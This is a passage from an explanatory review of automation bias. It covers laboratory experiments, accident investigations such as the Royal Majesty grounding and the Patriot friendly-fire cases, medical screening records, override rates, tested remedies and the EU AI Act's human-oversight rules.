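| Team's first answer | Wrong answer kept although an agent was right | Right answer dropped for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |

Among teams whose first answer was wrong, confident teams were about 15 times as likely as unsure ones to miss the agents' help, although the last cell contains only three cases.

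In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues unintentionally changed people's confidence when they paid some participants for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth and others under stricter rules. The easier target raised people's confidence in their own predictions, left their confidence in the model unchanged and made them less likely to choose the model. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts used algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

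The effect of task type is less consistent. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) lists task type and level of automation as signs of whether over-reliance or aversion will dominate. Logg and colleagues review earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. This may be sensible, since friends know a person's taste. But Logg's own participants gave an algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction.

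The effort needed to check advice should matter too, because people who can easily verify it have less need to decide based on whether they trust it. None of these experiments varied that effort. The Greek teachers had a list they could use to work out the fair mark, and the average teacher still stopped well short of it, so an easy check is not always enough. Beck's experiment instead varied the effort of correcting the AI. The extra work raised over-reliance but lowered under-reliance.

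### When the count creates the tendency

Much of the apparent conflict can come from the system's accuracy alone. In the earlier example, a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an aid answers 90% correctly, with independent errors. In 100 cases they disagree 26 times, and the aid is right in 18 of those. A doctor who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would, on average, reject good advice nine times and accept bad advice four times. A researcher who compared those totals might conclude that the doctor showed algorithm aversion.

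Now suppose the researcher plants so many errors that the aid is right only half the time. The doctor and the aid then disagree 50 times, and the aid is right in only ten of them. Tossing the same coin, the doctor would reject good advice five times and accept bad advice 20 times, which looks like automation bias. But the doctor behaves the same way in both scenarios, accepting half of the good advice and half of the bad.

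Experiments on forecasting usually give people an algorithm that outperforms them, so there are more chances to reject good advice than in experiments on automation bias, which often deliberately include far more errors than a real product would make and so give people more chances to follow bad advice. Researchers can account for this by dividing the number of times people make each mistake by the number of chances they had to make it, but the quiz results show that even those rates depend on which cases count as chances.

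### Both errors in the same person

One person can make both errors, as the doctors with the failing heart-sound aid and the dermatology physicians did. A single habit of thought can also lead to both. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight but also treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both misread the same shadow, their agreement adds little evidence, but a radiologist who treats the AI's reading as an independent second opinion will become too confident. The same person can then rely on the AI too little when it disagrees with them and too much when it agrees.

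These results are evidence against a general tendency to over-trust machines, which would lead people to accept good and bad advice alike and seldom reject a system that outperformed them. Instead, people often reject good advice when they are confident in their own answer, and accept bad advice when they have no firm answer or have never seen the system fail.

The aircraft, quiz and weight-guessing experiments are weaker evidence against automation bias as Mosier and Skitka defined it, because participants had to work out their own answer before they saw the advice. The Greek teachers saw the mark first, as users of many real systems do. Most of the average error they left in the marks appeared whether the mark was labelled as a machine's or a colleague's.

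## Records of systems in use and accident investigations

Accident investigations and routine records cover professionals at work, where nobody planted the errors, but few of them include an unaided baseline.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch thought the ship was 17 miles from its actual position. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the error began with a loose cable.

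The cable connecting the GPS receiver to its antenna separated about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect this change. Wind and sea pushed the ship off its track for about 33 hours, while the map on the radar screen kept showing it on course.

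The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small display. The display was in a chart room behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected the external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's position off the same display every hour, but none of them noticed the letters.

The officers had plenty of other information. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, showed the correct position. At about 7 p.m. the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar where he expected the one that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west, but glare kept him from seeing it and the map showed the ship where he thought it was. The second officer took over the watch at 8 p.m., and soon after 8:30 lookouts reported unexpected red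 lights to him. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged all these reports but did not act on them.

The officers on this voyage showed both forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. For most of the voyage, they did not consult the second receiver (the weak form). By the end, the second officer had received contrary evidence without looking for it, but he still relied on the map (the strong form).

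The crew also made many checks that could not have revealed the error. The captain had the officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always matched the map. The alarm they relied on compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass readings, the two positions could hardly differ.

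The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found that their positions differed by about a mile. This is hard to believe, because by about 7:20 the ship was passing the wrong buoy, and the NTSB found no sign that the second receiver had malfunctioned. He may have been protecting himself, or he may have remembered a check he never made, like the airline pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had not appeared.

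The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. It suggested that three and a half years of reliable service had persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. That was a mistake under the checking rule, because looking at the other receiver took seconds and the grounding cost about $7 million.

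### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The battery's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery's crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

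The Patriot crew had little other information to check the symbol against. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Waiting might have helped, since the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system.

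It is therefore doubtful that this was a commission error, which requires available information that contradicts the machine. The crew did check the computer's classification, but the check had the same weakness as on the Royal Majesty. It relied on the missing reply, which was already one of the criteria the Patriot computer used to identify a hostile missile, so it added little to the computer's classification. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, including classification criteria that were far too broad for the weapons Iraq had.

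After this accident, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April a Patriot nonetheless killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of what happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on a military summary, reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, that each one's report made the others more confident, and that the centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley, an Army psychologist, attributes the false missile track to radar interference in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that the officer at the centre ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

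The case is evidence of a different failure depending on which account is correct. If the centre ordered the launch, its officers accepted a wrong classification, encouraged by a second report that may have had the same source of error as the first. If Hawley is right, the officer wanted more time to decide and had lost track of what the machine would do next.

Hawley had earlier led a study of both shootings for the Army. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) named automation bias as part of the cause but warned against putting much of the blame on the operators. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects it detected, but the Army's training left this out and led the crews to overestimate the system's reliability.

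The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. Patriot batteries engaged 11 targets, two of them friendly, an error rate of 18%. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days, so the batteries shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even rare misclassifications make up a large share of the targets that operators see labelled as hostile. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

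The overall success rate also hides a difference between kinds of target. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target that a battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the system's good record gave the crew no evidence that this classification was reliable.

### A car stopped on the motorway

In February 2024, a Ford traveling at about 75 miles per hour hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a Texas highway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last half minute before the crash from the Ford's recordings.

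The Ford did not brake. Investigators could not tell whether a collision warning sounded because one of the car's recorders failed. The driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Street lamps lit the road, and a car ahead had swerved around the Honda. A camera that tracked the driver's eyes had triggered two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact.

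In the final five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB puts his total time looking at the road in that period at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The camera system, a second automated aid, also wrongly gave no warning. It classed him as attentive throughout because a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its timer.

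The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. It found that the system's failure to detect the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver's drunkenness.

The recordings are much better evidence that the driver was distracted than of what caused the distraction, because people also stare at navigation screens while steering by hand. The eye-tracking camera recorded data only when BlueCruise was on, so investigators could not compare his attention with and without the system. He owned the car, had driven it for more than 11,000 miles and understood the system's limits. The NTSB took this as support for over-reliance, but it is equally consistent with ordinary carelessness.

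### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to circular explanations based on complacency. An investigator finds that an operator failed to check something, calls the failure complacency, and then cites complacency as its cause. This relabels the failure without explaining it, and because any missed signal counts as proof of complacency, no evidence could show that it was absent. They also objected that people apply such concepts to situations the concepts were never meant to cover.

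In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this and similar criticisms by defending three related concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physiological signals and questionnaires, separately from task performance. Measuring a concept separately from the outcome makes it possible to test whether the concept explains that outcome.

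That answer works in the laboratory, where an experimenter can record how often people look at a gauge before anything goes wrong and compare that with a standard like the one Moray and Inagaki asked for. An accident investigator usually starts work after someone has already missed a problem.

The accidents above differ in how well they meet the objection. The Royal Majesty's second officer testified that he did not use the other receiver to verify the GPS. This habit predated the grounding, so citing it as a cause is not circular. There is no sign that the Tornado crew looked at less than they could have. In the Texas crash, the eye movements are independent evidence of inattention, but Dekker and Hollnagel warned about inferring over-reliance from inattention.

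### Wrong heart readings and marked mammograms

Routine records cover far more decisions than accident files do, including decisions that went well. Bogun and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, collected 2,298 electrocardiograms that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners. The label was wrong for 442 recordings from 382 patients.

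The doctors who had ordered the tests failed to correct the error for 92 of these patients, or 24%. Thirty-nine received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots, and 90 had further tests they did not need. Experiments on written cases cannot show this kind of harm.

It is less clear how many of the 92 errors the computer caused, because the records include no readings that doctors made without it. In Tsai's experiment, about five out of six errors that matched a wrong computer reading would probably have occurred anyway. If the same proportion applied here, the computer would have caused only about 15. The real number is probably higher, since few doctors would see atrial fibrillation in a normal recording unprompted. The records also cover only cases that the computer labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they can show commission errors but not the omissions that follow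 when a computer misses the condition.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American mammography facilities, seven of which introduced software that marks suspicious spots. With the software, radiologists at those seven correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. They caught 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, but that change could easily be due to chance.

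A larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015), found neither extra false alarms nor a benefit from computer-aided detection software. It covered more than 600,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way.

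The most telling comparison is among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it (odds ratio 0.53). For a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers unaided, that would mean catching about 78% with the software. This comparison removes differences in skill between users and non-users, but the women examined in each setting may still have differed. The confidence interval also runs from a very large effect to almost none.

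We would expect a loss of this kind if radiologists relaxed when the software left a film unmarked, as Alberdi's readers seem to have done in the experiment with missed cancers. But the records don't include what the software marked, so we can't tell from them whether the cancers radiologists missed were the ones it left unmarked.

### A randomised trial of newer software

Random assignment removes most of these doubts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. The AI's risk ratings also determined how many radiologists read each image, with two for high-risk images and usually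 one for low-risk images.

That arrangement involves less checking by design. If it had led radiologists to miss many cancers that the AI rated as low risk, doctors would have diagnosed them later, between screenings. Such cancers, called interval cancers, were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A rise from 73.8% to 80.5% with 12% fewer interval cancers implies that screening found about 29% more cancers. If it had found the same number, the drop in interval cancers alone would have raised the share of cancers found at screening to only about 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from additional cancers found at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms before the next screening.

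Radiologists in the trial may still have deferred to the AI when it was wrong. The trial did not measure this, but it showed that women were better off overall by comparing the final results of screening with and without AI. This is the comparison that matters to patients, and most studies of automation bias lack it. The older American software and the Swedish system also differ in accuracy and in how radiologists used them, so the difference in results does not show that radiologists have become more vigilant.

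### What an override rate means

Public agencies seldom know which of their decisions were right, so they tend to count how often staff depart from the computer's recommendation. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

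This figure alone can't establish that the human check was a formality, though critics often cite it as evidence of that and may be right. Suppose that in each of three offices, staff handle 1,000 recommendations and override ten, always correctly.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors staff notice | Overrides | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful staff | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
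| Staff who rarely check | 200 | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Staff who check but fear their managers | 200 | 150 | 10 | 190 |

All three offices have an override rate of 1%. In the last one, staff notice most of the errors but don't correct them, perhaps because an override needs a written justification or because a supervisor questions anyone who overrides often. This is not automation bias, and training staff to check more carefully would do little to change it.

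An agency could identify the accurate system by having someone re-examine a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the computer's output. In the other two offices, about 19% of accepted recommendations are wrong, so even a sample of 50 would probably include nine or ten errors. To tell those two offices apart, the agency would also need to know what staff thought before they deferred to the system. For instance, it could have them record their own view first.

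A further obstacle with the Polish system is that its profiles had no obvious right answer. Each profile was partly a prediction of how hard it would be for someone to find work and partly a decision about who should receive help.

High override rates are also hard to interpret. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many such alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so dismissing them can be good judgment. But it can also become a habit that leads doctors to dismiss important alerts. A doctor who dismisses nine out of ten alerts may still assume that a prescription without an alert is safe, and so show both under-reliance and automation bias.

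In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia courts that gave judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, along with a sentencing recommendation. The scores changed sentences, but judges often departed from the recommendations, particularly by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the algorithm tended to rate as high risk.

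The judges may have agreed with the predictions and still thought that young people deserved shorter sentences. A researcher who scored these decisions only by how well they predicted reoffending would call that leniency under-reliance. Stevenson and Doleac found that introducing the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In their simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. Counting overrides cannot show whether the judges should have deferred more, because that depends on how one weighs less imprisonment overall against longer sentences for the young.

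### When the aid is switched off

Long use of an aid may also change what people can do without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

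Automation bias can't directly explain this drop, because the doctors had no AI advice to follow and couldn't have been reassured by a lack of alerts. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills fits better. The two problems can still reinforce each other, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also less likely to notice when the AI misses one.

The study was not randomised. The patients whom doctors examined without the AI once it was available may have differed from those they had examined before, and a change in workload could also have contributed to the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

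Even if the AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for doctors with years of practice to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point out spots, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. A study that followed the same doctors through such a period could distinguish between the two explanations.

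## Experiments on ways to reduce automation bias

A remedy for automation bias has to make people better at telling wrong advice from right, because people who only become more suspicious can make more errors than before. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a warning label lowers the share of wrong advice that people accept by 20 percentage points. That prevents two errors in every 100 cases. But if the label also lowers the share of right advice they accept by three points, they reject 2.7 more correct recommendations per 100 cases. If those rejections lead to errors, the label causes more errors than it prevents.

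The label helps only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as it reduces acceptance of right advice, where *p* is the aid's reliability. That ratio is 9 for an aid that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. Experimenters often report only how people responded to wrong advice, so readers can't tell whether the remedy helped overall.

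### Training, orders and a second person

Skitka tested several remedies at once with 144 students, who did the same flight task as in her earlier experiment. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and worked through multiplication problems. Over four flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

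Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training, and the kind of training affected how many wrong directives the crew followed.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students must check the aid, and learned about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

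Learning about the two types of error reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. It had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no significant effect on either type.

The benefit of training is less certain than Skitka reports. She gives an *F* value of 12.80, but the value calculated from her averages and standard deviations is only about 3.8. *F* compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The lower value is still statistically significant, but the gap between the students who learned about the errors and those who were only told to check could easily be due to chance.

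The result for pairs is more surprising. If one student misses 31% of unflagged events, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and each student may also have left some of the watching to the other. Parasuraman and Manzey suspected that this kind of social loafing also occurs between people and machines.

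In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training did not eliminate the bias in Skitka's experiment, where the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but it would be misleading to say that training had no effect. However, Skitka did not report how often the trained students rejected correct directives. With an aid whose directives are right 90% of the time, the gain from training would disappear if students also rejected 2.3 more of every 100 correct ones.

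A simple warning about errors had a weaker effect in an experiment on hiring. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using an AI dashboard that made mistakes. In the first task, people who had read about possible errors opened 15.2 detail pages on average, compared with 8.3 in the control group.

The participants who read the warning did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five right applicants in each task, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group. The control group had little room to improve, so the experiment could have missed a benefit. The warning may also have redirected participants' attention without increasing it, because they spent less time than the control group on another part of the dashboard in both tasks.

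### Making people answer for their decisions

If people check less because they feel the machine shares responsibility, making them accountable should help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do the flight task while expecting to justify some part of their performance. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for responding quickly did not help. People therefore seem to put more effort into whatever they expect to explain, so asking staff to account for their speed is unlikely to make them check more.

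Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same idea on professional pilots in a 1998 simulator study. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. But the study had only about two dozen pilots, so if half were in each group, it was likely to detect only a very large effect, of more than one standard deviation. Airline pilots may also feel accountable whether or not an experimenter tells them they are.

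In a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also based their conclusion in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* on people who perceived themselves as accountable. But careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making people feel more accountable would not lead them to check more.

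Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment supports this suspicion. They told a third group that they were responsible for the decision. These people reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they did not check more or choose better. Being told you are responsible is weaker than expecting to defend a decision to someone, which may be why the students in the 2000 experiment responded and the people choosing applicants did not. Paying people for accuracy also had mixed results. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, it did little to reduce the proportional harm from wrong answers.

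Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a way to reduce automation bias. But their review covered only work published since 2015, so it left out the experiment in which accountability reduced the bias.

### Practice with an aid that fails

People can also learn about an aid's errors by experiencing them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Some practised with an aid that occasionally failed. They later looked at more of the information needed to check its diagnoses than people who had not seen it fail, but they still did not check everything.

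The people who made commission errors had checked little, but many others who checked too little made none. More checking is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that people made fewer errors, and 24 participants are too few to measure a difference in rare errors well. The later life-support experiment gives better evidence that seeing an aid fail makes people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

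People who see an automated aid's weaknesses early may go on distrusting it when it deserves more trust. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which some of the 116 participants saw a system's weaknesses first and others saw its strengths first. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors of over-reliance but underestimated what the system could do.

People in the life-support simulator could check a diagnosis they doubted. Dietvorst's forecasters had to bet on a prediction without checking it, so they could act on their new doubts only by abandoning a model that forecast better than they did. Failure training is therefore most promising where people can look for evidence, and it should include practice in finding it.

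### Showing how sure the aid is

If an aid is right 80% of the time but all its outputs look the same, its user has little help in deciding which ones to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that showed how confident the system was in each case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence change as conditions changed.

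Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence stalled significantly less often and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, which matters because wrong diagnoses had caused many stalls in Sarter and Schroeder's earlier experiment.

The checking rule shows why such a display could help even with a very reliable aid. In the earlier example with a one-minute check, checking all 1,000 outputs of an aid that makes ten errors would take 1,000 minutes and save only 900. If the aid marks 100 outputs as doubtful and these include nine of the ten errors, checking only the marked outputs would take 100 minutes and save about 810.

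The tenth error becomes more dangerous, because people have good reason not to check an output that the aid presents as certain. A confidence display also helps only if the aid is more often wrong when it reports low confidence. The quiz agent that answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence would have misled anyone who relied on that number.

Romeo and Conti review an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2025) in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. General feedback meant to calibrate the students' trust did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations.

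### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations expose an aid's mistakes, as designers often expect. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

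An explanation usually gives reasons for the answer the system has already chosen, so people get an argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Unless they can find a flaw in the argument, they think the system is more reliable but are no more likely to catch an error. The dermatologists in Chanda's study had a similar problem with citations that seemed to support the AI's wrong answers.

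Other experiments in Romeo and Conti's review show that changing the kind of explanation is not enough to reduce automation bias. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions several kinds of explanation, including examples of similar cases and descriptions of what would have changed the recommendation. None significantly improved their ability to detect incorrect recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied 220 psychiatrists and found that very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. More detail is not a reliable remedy either, because Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations added to the mental load in a personnel-selection study with 1,403 people.

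Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and an AI suggested one. If the AI also shows its route, a person can check it by following the line, which takes much less effort than solving a difficult maze.

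These explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes but made little difference in easy ones, because people could solve an easy maze about as quickly as they could check the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, much as in the checking rule. Their finding is compatible with Bansal's, since a highlighted phrase in a review does not let people test the AI's answer as a route through a maze does.

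Romeo and Conti conclude from the 35 studies they reviewed that explanations can make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They recommend designs that get people to verify the output. This recommendation is plausible, but they overstate part of the evidence. They write that more thorough checking improved decisions in the hiring experiment, but Kupfer and colleagues found only that people who checked more chose better applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49. A warning increased some kinds of checking but did not significantly improve choices.

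### Answering before seeing the advice

People who must answer before they see a system's recommendation have to work out an answer themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two others with 199 people who had to choose an ingredient to replace in a meal. Some answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The researchers called all three designs cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before they accept advice.

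People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw a suggestion with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was right, they performed about equally well either way, so the designs did not work just by making people reject more advice. However, the main comparison combined all three designs, so it is better evidence for making people think than for having them answer first.

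Participants found the forcing designs more demanding and liked them less. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most, so the designs may do least for those most inclined to accept a recommendation without thinking it through. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably have picked one that allowed more over-reliance.

Later results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 80 and 160 people, on judging a defendant's guilt. According to Romeo and Conti, participants were significantly more likely to agree with the AI's incorrect assessments if they saw them before forming their own judgment. But in the heart-sound trial, answering first did not help.

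Cabitza and colleagues (2023) studied 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists and found disadvantages both to showing doctors the AI's advice first and to having them answer first. Doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate, but wrong advice influenced them more. Doctors who answered first sometimes stuck to their own judgment when the AI disagreed, and when it agreed, they could become too trusting of it later. Answering first can therefore lead doctors to reject more good advice, which is a serious problem if the AI is better than the doctor.

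People also need enough time to form their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Cao and colleagues (2023) studied 40 people who looked at a problem before seeing the suggestion. Those who had more time for this first look trusted their own judgment more, and those who had less time for the final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion. An employer who requires a first answer but allows only seconds for it may get a guess that gives little protection against automation bias.

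### Why omission errors are harder to reduce

The remedies differ in which mistakes they reduce, and few experimenters have measured all three.

| Remedy | Commission errors | Omission errors | Rejection of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the two errors | Fewer | No significant change | Not reported |
| Order to verify, "Verify" prompt or second crew member | No significant change | No significant change | Not reported |
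| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer among students, no significant effect among pilots | Fewer among students, no significant effect among pilots | Not established |
| Practice with a failing aid | Fewer in the life-support simulator | Not established | Can increase, and was the only possible harm in the forecasting experiments |
| Showing confidence in each case | Fewer stalls with an icing aid | Not established | Not established |
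| Explanations | Often more, but fewer if they make checking easier | Little evidence | Often less |
| Answering first | Fewer in some experiments | Little direct evidence | No clear change in one experiment, possible increase in another |

The gap in the omission column exists partly because most of these remedies work through the aid's output. A "Verify" prompt, a confidence score or an explanation can accompany a recommendation, but when an aid misses a problem, it usually makes no recommendation.

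To make fewer omission errors, people have to search without being prompted. Accountability for accuracy can encourage this, because people expect to be held responsible for missed events as well as wrong actions. Answering first should also help if people search the whole image or record before looking at the aid. That may be one reason missing marks did little harm in the British mammography trial, where readers were told to study the films first.

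### A legal duty to remain aware

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in recruitment and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Overseers must also be able to understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them.

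Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

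The same regulation relaxed a separate duty on training. Companies that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, but must take measures to help them learn. This weakens a remedy for automation bias that is supported by modest evidence.

Awareness alone is a limited safeguard, since even students who had learned about both types of error made many of them. Article 14 requires more than awareness, but it sets no minimum share of a system's errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions, an override and a stop button without knowing whether anyone notices when the system is wrong.

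The article also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Skitka's pairs show why the checks should be separate, since two people who share one screen and one task may leave the checking to each other and miss mistakes they can catch by working independently.

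### Designing agents for the people who supervise them

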